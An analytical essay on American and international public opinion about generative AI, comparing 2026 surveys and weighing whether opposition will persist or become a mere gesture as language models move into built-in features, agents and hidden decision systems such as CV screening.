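# Public backlash against generative AI, and whether it will last once language models move beyond chat

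## The backlash today and what "beyond chat" means

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or code from patterns learned in data. Much of the public argument concerns one type, the large language model (LLM). Companies train LLMs on very large amounts of text to process and produce language, and these models now also run tools such as web browsers. Most people first encountered LLMs through a chat interface, a product in which a person knowingly types or speaks to a model and reads its replies. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

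Dislike of generative AI has grown over the same years as its use. "Backlash" here means negative attitudes to AI and the actions people take because of them, from boycotts to votes and laws. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. It also found that 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next twenty years, while 16% expected it to be good. The attitude-use gap is the difference between what people say about AI and how much they use it.

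### Three ways out of the chat window

Someone who opens a chatbot knows it is AI and has chosen to use it. As LLMs move beyond chat, people may encounter them without knowing it or choosing to. This move is happening by three routes.

Built-in AI is a model inside a product or service that people already use for something else. A common example is a search engine that shows an AI summary above its links. Readers can see the summary, which is often labeled, but they didn't ask for it and may not realize what it is. In a survey of Americans by Gottfried and colleagues, 60% said they read such summaries, 30% said they did not, and 10% were not sure. Labels matter a good deal here because of the disclosure effect, the change in how people rate the same thing once they learn that AI made it or is in it.

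An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input. A traveller might ask one to find and book a flight under a certain price, and the agent then searches, compares options, fills in the forms and pays. The traveller sees the result and perhaps a log of the agent's steps. The agent may look like a human customer to the airline. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* describes agents that navigate complex websites and submit forms that researchers cannot distinguish from those submitted by humans.

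Decision systems are software that scores, ranks or selects people, for example for jobs, loans, housing or benefits. Suppose an employer's software ranks applications before a recruiter opens any of them. A rejected applicant gets an email or no reply, does not see the score or what went into it, and often has no way of knowing that software was involved. Such systems are older than LLMs and many still don't use them, though LLMs can now process the free text in CVs, which earlier software handled badly. The employer is the customer, so applicants who dislike automated screening can't opt out as easily as they could stop using a chatbot. They would have to stop applying for jobs.

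The routes overlap in practice. For example, an agent can run inside office software and rank job candidates there. The categories therefore describe what the person affected can notice and refuse.

### What counts as backlash, and what counts as performance

Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (May 2026) grouped together several quite different events. A crowd booed the Florida property executive Gloria Caulfield when she told a graduation ceremony that AI is the next Industrial Revolution. Polls were unfavourable to AI. Developers had cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter, amid local resistance. Four forms of backlash should be considered separately, because one can grow while another shrinks.

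Attitudes are the views people give pollsters, while consumer refusal means declining to buy, watch or use something because it involves AI. The two are easy to confuse. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) reports that 49% take a negative view of AI-made advertisements and 19% a positive one, but these figures measure attitudes, not whether people stop buying the products. Workers and artists resist through strikes, contract terms, lawsuits over training data or by not using tools their employers have paid for. Political backlash covers votes, campaigns, planning fights and legislation. It depends on salience, the weight an issue has in public attention and voting, as distinct from the opinions people give when asked about it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported in October on an Associated Press and NORC poll that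 found little confidence in either party on AI. The 64% figure doesn't show how many of those people would change their vote over the issue.

Sceptics of the backlash often call it performative. As an insult, the word is about sincerity, which is very hard to measure from outside. A definition that evidence can test is opposition that demands little of the speaker and changes neither their own conduct nor what companies and governments do. Both conditions must hold. Voting for a candidate who promises to regulate AI takes little effort but can change the law, so it isn't performative. An illustrator who turns down all work involving AI, loses income and persuades no client doesn't fit the definition either, because she has made a sacrifice and changed her own conduct. The booing crowd is a more plausible case. Booing requires no sacrifice, and the label fits if the people who booed kept using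 ChatGPT as before and no company or legislature did anything differently.

Politicians read polls and investors notice crowds, so many easy gestures can, over time, have an effect together that none had alone. Any finding of "no effect" should therefore state its date, and one from 2026 could easily be premature.

### How many Americans object

The longest useful series comes from Pew, which has asked American adults since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the "more concerned" share was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The share who are more excited than concerned is now 9%, half what it was in 2021.

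Among adults as a whole, then, concern rose in one step between 2022 and 2023 and has been mostly flat since. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern across its own international survey. The timing fits the arrival of ChatGPT, so some of the backlash may be a reaction to chatbots, but some of the concern is evidently older than ChatGPT. More than a third of Americans were already mainly worried in 2021, when Pew introduced the subject as computer programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures.

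Adults under 30 are the exception to the flat trend. According to McClain and Park, the share of them who are "more concerned" rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% and then 55%, the first time a majority has given that answer.

A single poll question can mislead, even when the sample is carefully drawn. Max Roser of Our World in Data therefore compared five recent American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026). He included only surveys with probability samples, for which pollsters select people at random so that nearly every adult has a chance of inclusion. The five were Pew's June survey, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and an Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, reported in ABC News' *Most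 Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

| Survey, 2026 | Subject of the question | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, June (McClain and Park) | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | Whether AI does more harm or good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on the U.S. over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
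| Quinnipiac University, March | Harm or good in one's own day-to-day life | 55% | not offered | 34% |
| ABC News, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | not offered | 42% |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row, which is Roser's main point and seems solid. The ratio is nearly six to one in Pew's data but about four to three in the ABC poll. The claim that most Americans are negative about AI holds for three of the five questions.

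Much of the difference between the polls comes from whether they offer a middle option. When they do, a third to a half of respondents choose it, and very few give a positive answer. Without one, the positive share rises to 34% or 42%, while the negative share rises less. The questions also cover different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many people in the middle lean mildly favourable when they have to choose. Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement separately, and found 80% of Americans at least somewhat concerned and 35% at least somewhat excited. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% must be both.

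Strong opinions are much more lopsided. In the ABC poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good. People also judge AI's effect on their own lives less harshly than its effect on society. Respondents called AI bad for society by 57% to 42%, but split 50% to 49% on whether it was good or bad for them personally.

The five surveys are less consistent about the direction of change. In Gallup's polling, the share who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. Quinnipiac's share rose from 44% to 55% in eleven months. Annenberg interviewed largely the same people in early spring and summer 2026 and found no significant change in the impact they expected from AI, although their opposition to nearby data centres rose sharply. The evidence of growing dislike is strongest for young people, among whom Gallup's series rose from 27% in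 2024 to 47% in 2026 and Pew's moved in the same direction.

None of these surveys measures attitudes toward chatbots alone. Quinnipiac told respondents that AI lets computers do human tasks such as creating text and images or making decisions, which covers nearly everything described in this section. A person who answers "more harm than good" may be thinking of a chatbot, a fake video, or a rejected loan application.

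### Why opt-in polls are a poor guide

Many of the figures in the press come from opt-in polls. One of these, a May poll by YouGov (2026) for The Economist, found 51% of Americans pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society and 25% optimistic. As Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) explains, the Economist/YouGov polls recruit respondents online, often for pay, instead of selecting them at random. Some respondents click through the questions as fast as they can to collect the reward.

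Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) shows how large the errors in opt-in polls can be. When Pew asked an opt-in sample whether they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of those under 30 said yes, though the true share rounds to zero. In another opt-in poll, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth; when Pew asked its own random panel the same question, the figure was 3%. Such errors are concentrated in rare opinions and among people who claim to be young. The YouGov result for all adults is close to those of the probability surveys and may well be about right. An opt-in figure for people in their twenties deserves much less trust, which matters because that is the group whose opinion is changing.

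LLMs have added to the problems of online surveys because participants can use them to write their answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study in which 45% of paid online participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. This is only weak evidence that a chatbot wrote the answers, and researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for the recruitment company Prolific, argue that warnings of an existential threat to online surveys are exaggerated and conflate separate risks.

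### Outside the United States

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most countries surveyed. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers 25 countries in the first half of 2025. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. About half were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with 16% in South Korea. But in the report's chapter *Concern and excitement about AI*, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) found no country where the mainly excited were the largest group. In 15 countries, the largest group was equally concerned and excited.

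The age pattern differs too. In most of these countries older people worry more than younger people, sometimes by a wide margin. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. In the United States that gap was already small in 2025, and in the ABC poll of October 2026 it was reversed, with 65% of under-30s calling AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. Knowing more about AI also doesn't seem to reassure Americans. In many of the 25 countries, according to Poushter and colleagues, excitement is more common among those who have heard a lot about AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were more often excited than those who knew hardly anything, but they were also more often very concerned, by 50% to 31%.

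For its 2026 AI Monitor, Ipsos asked people in 32 countries about "products and services using AI", wording that is closer to built-in AI than Pew's. Excitement and nervousness were nearly equal worldwide, and often the same people felt both. *The British reserve*, also from Ipsos, reports that 62% of Britons are nervous, against an average of 50%, and only 29% are excited. The Monitor relies mostly on online panels, which over-represent educated city-dwellers in poorer countries, so its global averages probably make AI look somewhat more popular than it is. Even so, ambivalence is the more common mood internationally, and a forecast about the American backlash may not apply to South Korea or India.

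### The question in two parts

What will happen to the backlash when people encounter LLMs less often in a chat window and more often inside other products, through agents, or in decisions they never see? Opposition could last in one or more of its four forms, or it could shrink into performance, as defined above.

The other part of the question is whether opposition, however long it lasts, will lead to action on the harms that matter. The main test is algorithmic bias, which means systematic differences in how a system treats groups of people that the purpose of the decision does not justify. For example, screening software might mark down equally qualified applicants from one group. The victims seldom see this happen. Americans could dislike AI for decades, boycott its advertisements and vote against its data centres without changing that software. The anger could also die down after producing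 a law that forces employers to test the software.

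## The forecast that opposition will become a gesture

One bleak forecast is that as LLMs move beyond chat, people will keep complaining about AI but their complaints will stop mattering, and no one will object to the systems that do the most damage.

No single writer seems to have made this whole argument. The version below combines partial statements by several writers, some of whom would probably reject its conclusion. Each step comes with the evidence that would refute it.

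1. People dislike the AI that they can see. This is wrong if they dislike AI just as much when they know of it only by report, as with software that screens job applicants.
2. Companies are moving AI to places where people can't see it. Labelling laws, advertising or the data centres themselves might keep it in view.
3. People will keep using the products that contain it. The step fails if use falls and stays down, or if enough customers pay for AI-free alternatives to change what companies sell.
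4. Objecting to AI will then cost nothing and change nothing. Against this would count objectors who keep making real sacrifices, or whose votes, contracts and lawsuits keep changing what companies and governments do.
5. Harms in the unseen systems will go unopposed. Courts, regulators, reporters or organised groups could disprove this by acting on those harms without waiting for the public to get angry.

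A chain like this is less likely to be true than it sounds. If each step has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the whole chain has only about a 33% chance. Step 5 also follows from step 4 only if public anger was restraining the hidden systems, and it is far from obvious that it was restraining software that ranks CVs.

### Technologies that people stop noticing

The first two steps appear most plainly in Dejan AI's *Anti-AI sentiment attaches to visible AI*, a collection of polls and experiments from a search-marketing firm. Most of the hostility it documents is directed at things people can see, such as chatbots, AI-made songs and data centres, and several of the experiments show the disclosure effect. Spam filters, fraud scoring and camera autofocus have used machine learning for years without a label, and none of the surveys in the collection covers them. The firm expects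 AI to run unnoticed in the background by 2030, but gives little argument for that date.

A gap in the polling isn't evidence that people are content. The step is also hard to test with a survey, because a pollster can't ask about unseen AI without pointing it out. Dejan AI reports one result that counts against it. In Gallup's May 2026 poll, 69% of Americans said that AI does a worse job than a person at recommending whom to hire, about the same as for driving (68%) and more than for medical advice (62%). Applicants don't see hiring software at work, but they have heard of it or can imagine it, which may be enough to make them distrust it.

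The idea behind step 2 is much older than LLMs. In *The Computer for the 21st Century*, the computer scientist Mark Weiser (1991) wrote that "the most profound technologies are those that disappear." One of his examples was the electric motor. Around 1900, a typical factory had a single engine that drove dozens or hundreds of machines through shafts and pulleys. Small, cheap motors then made it possible to give each tool its own motor, and later to put many motors in one machine. The manual for an ordinary car of Weiser's day listed 22 motors and 25 solenoids. Drivers might notice each one start if they concentrated, but they had no reason to.

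But Weiser was describing attention, not consent. Writing, another of his examples, is in plain sight on street signs and sweet wrappers, but readers have stopped noticing it as a technology. A car's motors are hidden but do what the driver wants, whereas software that rejects a job applicant works for the employer, who may never mention it. People can forget about a motor because it doesn't bother them, but they may not be as calm about a rejection once they learn how it happened. Testing the forecast would require comparing hidden AI that works for the user with hidden AI that acts on the user, and according to Dejan AI, no published experiment has done this.

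AI can also drop out of public debate if people stop calling it AI. The tendency to do this once a technique works is known as the "AI effect". Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, described how critics reclassified each solved problem, from chess to symbolic algebra, as something other than intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler's version was that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. If the same happens to LLMs, the share of people who tell pollsters they dislike "AI" could fall even if no one changes their mind about any product.

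There is little sign of that so far. McCorduck was writing about whether people judged machines to be intelligent, not whether customers liked them, and many companies now advertise with the word "AI". Others have to disclose that they use it. Dejan AI notes that European Union rules on marking AI-generated content apply from August 2026. It also reports that about 8,000 games released on Steam, the online shop, in the first half of 2025 carried an AI disclosure, against roughly 1,000 in all of 2024. In January 2026, however, Valve, which owns Steam, narrowed its requirement to AI that players encounter in the game, which excludes developers' behind-the-scenes tools.

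Leon Furze's 2023 essay *What happens when Generative AI disappears into the woodwork?* comes closest to the full forecast. Furze, who works on AI in education, borrowed a comparison from Vincent Mosco's book *The Digital Sublime* (2004), in which electricity began as a novelty and ended as wiring behind the wall. He thought generative AI was beginning to change in the same way. Companies were replacing talk of "magic" with neutral names such as "Copilot", and Apple mostly avoided the term AI. Schools that had recently asked whether to allow ChatGPT were adopting products built directly on an OpenAI model. Furze argued that people stop asking questions once AI is part of familiar products, and that soon only a few dedicated reporters and professional ethicists would still raise concerns. His argument covers steps 2 and 5 of the forecast and part of step 4. He meant it as a warning, and he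 didn't accuse the remaining critics of posturing.

Three years later, the prediction about criticism looks wrong, or at least premature. Concern among Americans has held steady since 2023, and it has risen among young Americans. This is an imperfect test, because chatbot use also grew over that period, making AI more visible even as companies built it into search engines and office software.

Furze's historical examples are weaker. He says people stopped caring about the climate impact of the electricity grid and the monopolies of the telephone networks. But an American government lawsuit led to the break-up of AT&T's telephone monopoly in 1984, long after the telephone had become ordinary, and coal-fired power is among the most contested subjects in climate politics. In both cases, people could object to the industry without disliking phones or electric light.

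### Signals and abstainers

Step 4 draws on essays about the motives of AI's critics. In *why smart people make weak arguments*, Josh May argues that opposition has spread to knowledge workers whom the technology doesn't necessarily threaten, partly because people now use an anti-AI identity to signal moral seriousness and solidarity. He adds that anyone who dissents invites a pile-on. In *It Was Never a War*, Bob Hutchins describes the resistance as real grief, but says it has no opponent to fight because the technology will keep advancing either way. He thinks both the critics and the enthusiasts are performing.

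Neither argument settles whether the protests have effects, since people can do effective things for vain reasons. May's account suggests they have some, because people who keep quiet for fear of a pile-on have already changed their behaviour. In a better-documented case, *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), a study of queer and disabled fiction writers, recounts how the publisher Angry Robot withdrew a planned use of generative AI less than a week after announcing it, because of anger on social media. Posting an angry message takes almost no effort, as the definition of performance requires, but the definition also requires that nothing changes, and here the publisher dropped its plan.

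That study also concludes that online backlash can lead publishers to "reduce, remove, or hide" their use of AI. Protesters get what they wanted when a publisher removes AI, but when a publisher hides it instead, their protest has caused step 2 of the forecast.

Some objectors do make sacrifices. In 2025 the press adopted the name "AI vegans" for people who abstain from generative AI on principle, typically because companies trained it on other people's work without consent, because of its environmental impact, or because they think using it harms the user. *Why I don't use generative AI* (2026) is by an academic who refuses to use LLMs, especially for writing code. The author admits being in the minority at work and having no argument that would persuade colleagues. The author's first reason is that using the products gives more power to an industry that uses its power to cause harm.

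Abstaining changes the abstainer's own conduct even if no colleague ever follows, so it isn't performative as defined earlier. But it will get harder to do. Food vegans can read the ingredients, while AI vegans can't tell what to refuse when their bank, search engine and employer all run LLMs out of sight. Avoiding every product that might contain one would mean giving up far more than ChatGPT. Some may keep calling themselves AI vegans but refuse little besides chatbots, which are easy to spot. Sincere opposition seems most likely to become a gesture in this way, without anyone having to be a hypocrite.

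It also shows that step 4 is ambiguous. As AI spreads into other products, abstaining becomes difficult, but complaining remains easy. The forecast therefore holds only if most objectors complain rather than abstain.

*Rainy Day Thoughts on AI* (2026) defends abstention against the charge that it achieves nothing. It compares a single abstainer to a raindrop on a mountain, and answers those who think AI is too big to stop by citing leaded petrol and asbestos, which were phased out despite fierce resistance. These examples fit AI better than the essay shows, because the lead and the asbestos were both hidden inside other products. Drivers kept buying petrol throughout, much as step 3 predicts for AI, and the lead was still removed. But regulators removed it, on evidence of poisoning, and drivers who gave up their cars contributed little.

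### Whether the objectors are a vocal minority

In *Dream Machine*, a book on AI in the creative industries, British practitioners Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) go further and say that the backlash was never widespread. In their account, a small, very active group dominates the argument on social media while a silent majority adopts the tools. They write that the opponents have "virtually no leverage" over economic trends, software use or mass consumer behaviour.

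People who make this forecast base it partly on polls. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reported that 55% of people across 26 countries saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, up from 52% in 2022. A 2024 YouGov poll in 17 markets found that nearly a third of consumers had become more positive about generative AI over the previous year, while 22% had become more negative.

Newer and better surveys have superseded those figures, at least for the United States. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five of the 2026 random-sample surveys that Roser compared, and were a majority in three. The international trend has also reversed. Dejan AI reports from Ipsos's 2026 survey that the share of people who said the benefits outweigh the drawbacks fell from the previous year in 17 of the 28 countries with figures for both years. Woodbridge and O'Hare rely on nearly the same question.

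Their other evidence is two films from 2024. Online campaigners called for a boycott of the horror film *Late Night with the Devil* over three brief AI-generated images, and digital artists mocked the AI-made posters for *Civil War*. Both films did well. This supports step 3, since people who dislike AI art will apparently still buy a ticket when AI made a tiny part of the production. But three images and some posters are a mild provocation, and we can't tell from two successes how many people stayed at home.

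The people who act on their objections to AI could still be a "vocal minority" even if most people object to it. That would fit the forecast better than the book's own picture does, because steps 3 and 4 predict something close to a majority that dislikes AI but mostly carries on as before.

The book itself contains some counterexamples on leverage. Woodbridge and O'Hare record that Bandcamp, an online music shop, banned AI music outright in January 2026. They also report that an agreement reached by the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA in spring 2026 requires consent and payment when producers use AI replicas of performers. They trace those terms partly to the anger over Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated "actress" that a company promoted at the Zurich Film Festival in September 2025. These examples show objectors changing what companies may do, which is enough to cast doubt on step 4,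 even though they don't show power over mass consumer behaviour.

Two of these writers also touch on step 5, but they give a different reason for it than Furze does. Woodbridge and O'Hare cite the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who argues that "AI panic" journalism draws attention away from problems such as algorithmic discrimination. The essay *make ai boring again* similarly warns that people who hate everything about AI make it easier to dismiss specific and frightening harms, such as letting AI decide whom to jail. Furze expects people to stop caring, whereas these writers think people are loudly concerned about the wrong things. If indiscriminate hatred of AI is distracting people from bias, a quieter debate might help, and the decline in step 4 would make step 5 less likely instead of leading to it.

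### Three ways opposition could fall

A drop in opposition wouldn't prove the forecast right. Opposition might have become a gesture, but someone might instead have dealt with the grievance, or it might have gone dormant, so that people rarely think about it but would still object if reminded.

A woman who dislikes the AI summaries in her search engine might stop complaining because the company added an off switch and she used it. She got what she wanted, so her silence is good news. If she has only got used to the summaries, she may say nothing for years and then be furious when a newspaper finds that they gave dangerous medical advice. Her opposition has become a gesture if she complains about the summaries every week but still reads them every day, and the company ignores her.

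A pollster could easily confuse the first two cases, since she might give the same mild answer in both. Explaining what the product does and asking again could separate them, because a dormant objection should come back. Identifying the gesture requires evidence about behavior and company decisions. The five-step argument leaves out dormancy, a serious omission because a single scandal can revive a dormant objection.

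Some opposition could also end for good reasons. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, trace several harms to the chat form. Where a search engine would list many sources, a chatbot usually gives one fluent answer, which hides disagreement and gives users little reason to contest what they read. Its friendly tone encourages people to treat it as a companion, and a conversation that began as homework help can turn into one about a mental health crisis. Because anyone can type a request, people with no technical skill can make fake sexual images of others.

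Their remedy includes more tools built for one task, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and AI built unobtrusively into existing software, with inputs and outputs that users can check. Where such tools were adopted, people who objected to fake intimacy or false authority would have less to object to. Chat could also improve. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) treats the chatbot's single authoritative voice as one design choice among many, and proposes systems with several personas or a process of deliberation. It is a research agenda, so we don't yet know whether the public would resent such systems less.

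Ghosh and colleagues also rate how strongly nine kinds of harm are associated with different types of AI system. They associate LLM chatbots strongly with all nine. For single-task tools, they judge three to be largely inapplicable: loss of user autonomy, damage to relationships, and new abuses such as deepfakes. The other six still apply in part, including job losses, concentrated power, environmental damage and the difficulty of challenging an output. They associate this difficulty strongly with general AI, a broad category that includes automated decision systems. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and discrimination isn't one of the nine harms. Still, the harms that largely disappear without a chatbot are mostly not the ones a rejected job applicant would complain about. The researchers warn that new tools will reproduce many of the old harms if they depend on the same concentrated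 computing power, data and labour, whatever their interface.

Whether opposition lasts depends largely on what replaces chat. The tools that Ghosh and colleagues favour leave the user to frame the problem and judge the result. An agent that books the flight or writes the report takes over more of the work than a chatbot does, so worries about lost skills could grow. Someone who gave up chatbots because they felt manipulative might be content with AI in a spreadsheet, but an academic who refuses to add to the industry's power would still object.

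## The view that opposition will last because its causes lie outside the interface

The rival forecast is based on people like that academic. If they object mainly to the companies that make AI, to who gets rich from it, or to never having had a choice about it, then moving LLMs out of the chat window won't address their objections and may add to them. Several prominent writers hold some version of this view, though few of them discuss interfaces.

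### Distrust older than ChatGPT

The economist Paul Krugman gives the fullest list of causes in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?* (June 2026). He argues that AI companies told the public their technology would do terrible things, partly to impress investors. Employers and software makers are forcing AI on people, and data centres make its drawbacks visible. Americans had already stopped trusting technology companies before ChatGPT existed. Most want less inequality, and they now associate AI with a few very rich men. Krugman thinks these causes, none of which depends on a chat interface, reinforce one another.

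Krugman's evidence for the older distrust comes from Pew. In 2015, 71% of Americans said technology companies had a positive effect on the way things were going in the country, and 17% said negative. That goodwill had gone by 2022, which Krugman blames on the harms of social media and "enshittification", companies making their products worse once customers depend on them. The 2026 essay *Artificial Debates* cites a different series, in which the share of Americans who said digital technology made the world better fell from 65% in 2000 to 51% in 2013. The mood turned at different times in the two series, but before ChatGPT in both.

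So chatbots didn't create the distrust, but it's harder to say whether the distrust created the dislike of AI. Distrust that already existed in 2022 can't by itself explain why concern about AI jumped the following year. More likely, it shaped how people reacted when ChatGPT arrived. In that case, visible AI mattered at the start, even if the dislike no longer depends on it.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has reached a similar diagnosis. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports on a long post he wrote on X in August. He says ordinary people have suspected for decades that companies, governments and the tech industry are always "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He doesn't think advertising can fix this, because most people would see an advert promising that AI will cure cancer as a deception, whereas "actually curing cancer"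 would work.

Amodei and Krugman disagree about the industry's own warnings. Amodei said in 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Krugman thinks the public believed him. Amodei denies that such warnings are the main cause of the backlash. He is not a neutral judge, but the timing partly supports him, because the jump in concern came two years before that warning. However, the later rise was among adults under 30, who are the people looking for entry-level jobs.

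Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, connects the distrust to money. In The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), he says that many Americans aren't convinced they will be among the winners from AI, and that they base this on the past 20 years of technology. If he is right, people are making a prediction from experience, and a new interface won't change it, though higher pay might.

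In *AI populism's warning shots*, the writer Jasmine Sun (2026) describes "AI populists", who see AI as a project that an elite is pushing onto an unwilling public, and who therefore don't much care whether ChatGPT is useful to them. Dave Karpf, in *AI populism is a term that obscures more than it reveals*, objects that her label combines people who fear human extinction with residents who attend zoning meetings about energy prices, though the two groups have practically nothing in common. He agrees that the industry's size made some backlash inevitable. If Karpf is right about the groups, the backlash should be hard to end with any single concession, since cheaper electricity would do nothing for someone who fears extinction. The groups may also struggle to agree on a demand.

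### AI that nobody asked for

Some critics think people object to the way companies introduce AI. In the Harvard Gazette's *You take AI, I'll take my iPod (if I can find it)*, the technology analyst Sara Watson says people are "taking issue with the lack of consent". They never agreed to use AI, but it keeps arriving in their software upgrades and devices.

Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says many consumers use AI mostly because they can't escape it. Her examples are AI answers in Google searches and helplines where callers may get an AI voice with fake typing in the background. She attributes this to AI firms' huge capital spending, which gives them a reason to push AI everywhere whether or not customers want it. Krugman makes the same complaint about workplaces. He thinks employers impose AI partly because financial markets reward companies for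 adopting it.

Unavoidable use is one explanation for the gap between people's attitudes toward AI and their use of it, since people may disapprove of AI they can't avoid using. It can't explain the whole gap, because Pew's 49% counts people who use chatbots, and outside work most of them presumably open one by choice.

If the consent argument is right, the backlash should grow as AI moves beyond chat, contrary to the forecast in the previous section. Every product that gains an AI feature gives more people something they didn't agree to.

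In *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, the ethicist Odia Kane (2026) compares the choices app users have with consent in medical research. Study participants learn the aims, procedures and risks beforehand, and can usually withdraw at any time. App users are rarely as well informed or as free to withdraw. Someone can turn off location tracking on social media, but a ride-hailing app will still need it, and giving up the smartphone means losing touch with other people. Kane calls these false choices. They could help explain why so many people distrust AI but keep using it.

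But lack of consent can't be enough to cause opposition by itself. Email providers added spam filters without asking users, and hardly anyone resents them. People seem to mind a feature they didn't ask for when they already dislike it or distrust the company behind it, so the consent argument depends on the other causes more than its supporters suggest.

Krugman complains that Google put AI into its search engine without letting people opt out. Google and other companies could easily fix this by offering an off switch. If people were still angry after that, lack of consent would not be the main problem.

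The argument also requires people to notice that they have been given AI. It fits the AI summary above search results very well. It fits agents only in part, because a traveller who sends an agent to book a hotel room has agreed to use AI, while the hotel clerk who has to deal with the agent has not. A job applicant has the strongest complaint about consent when a model scores her CV without her knowledge, but she won't object because she doesn't know it happened.

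### Whether people want their lives automated

In *The People Do Not Yearn for Automation* (April 2026), Nilay Patel, who edits the technology site The Verge, argues instead that the industry suffers from "software brain", the habit of seeing the whole world as databases that code can control. AI suits much of business because it does work like that, but most of life doesn't, and he thinks people hate AI because it reduces them to data. His main evidence is that Apple, Google and Amazon have tried for over a decade to interest ordinary people in smart-home products such as automated lights and thermostats, with little success.

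Of the arguments in this section, Patel's is the most relevant to agents. An agent that arranges a dinner with friends works better if it can read the user's email, calendar and messages, which are often in different companies' systems. Patel thinks asking people to connect all of these frightens them, and he can't imagine a reward that would make it worthwhile.

That last claim is probably too strong. As Kane's ride-hailing example shows, people do hand over personal data when a service they want requires it. The smart home is also an odd precedent for a backlash, because people who didn't care for automated lights didn't buy them, and no one campaigned against them. If the smart home is a guide, people will be indifferent to agents that stay optional and angry only if banks or employers start to require them.

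Patel's argument also contains some tension. He says AI doesn't have a marketing problem because people are reacting to their own experience of ChatGPT, Google's summaries and the junk in their feeds. He cites a Gallup poll of Generation Z, the heaviest users, in which the share who felt hopeful about AI fell from 27% to 18% in a year, while the share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%. If bad experiences caused this, the interface matters and better products could win some of these people back, but if they are angry about their job prospects, better products could make things worse.

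Patel also cites Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan's supreme court, who wants a fully automated arbitration system. She told him that people will accept a worse outcome as fairer if they feel heard, and that AI can listen all day. Patel is sceptical. Even if McCormack is right, her argument applies only when people know they are dealing with an automated system, so it doesn't cover software that ranks CVs without applicants knowing.

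### Regulation, or a movement to ban AI

A grievance can last without changing what companies and governments do. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) describes a reform cycle in which advocates promise wide benefits from a new technology, problems accumulate, and researchers document them. The public demands action, and policymakers respond with rules. The article's examples are cars, television and the internet, but it gives no dates for them, so it's hard to tell whether a cycle takes five years or fifty.

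The reform cycle begins with evidence, so it could reach harms that most people never see. Brookings names racial bias in facial recognition as one such harm. That bias was relatively easy to document because researchers can run the software on photographs of people whose identity they know and count the errors. But an employer's ranking software runs inside the company, on applications that outsiders can't see, so the cycle may never start.

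*Artificial Debates*, whose author comes from Hungary and claims some knowledge of populism, rejects this kind of scenario as naive. The essay expects an opportunistic political force to build a professional movement around anti-AI feeling and demand a ban on AI, not regulation. It gives three reasons: radical messages are easier to communicate than moderate ones, many voters already agree, and, most importantly, nobody has made the case for AI. There is therefore no ready answer when a populist asks why we are building something that its own makers call dangerous.

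The essay draws on a British survey of nearly 3,000 adults, which sorted respondents into groups. In one group, the "Disengaged Traditionalists", 83% were concerned about AI, although only 31% had ever used it. Researchers usually build such groups from people's answers, so the combination of high concern and low use may partly reflect how the group was defined. Even so, most of these people can't have got their worries from using a chatbot, and moving AI out of the chat interface is unlikely to calm them.

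So far the essay looks right about the opportunism and less right about the ban. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that 21 possible Democratic presidential candidates nearly quadrupled their mentions of technology on X between January and mid-October. The count includes posts about phones in schools, and a nonprofit that campaigns for tech regulation commissioned it. *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda ahead of 2028*, a 2026 report by ABC News, describes a group called Tomorrow Together that spent $6.5 million on the midterms and is now putting $1.1 million into research on how to talk to voters about AI. But the group supports candidates who want more regulation, which is the moderate position the essay expects to lose.

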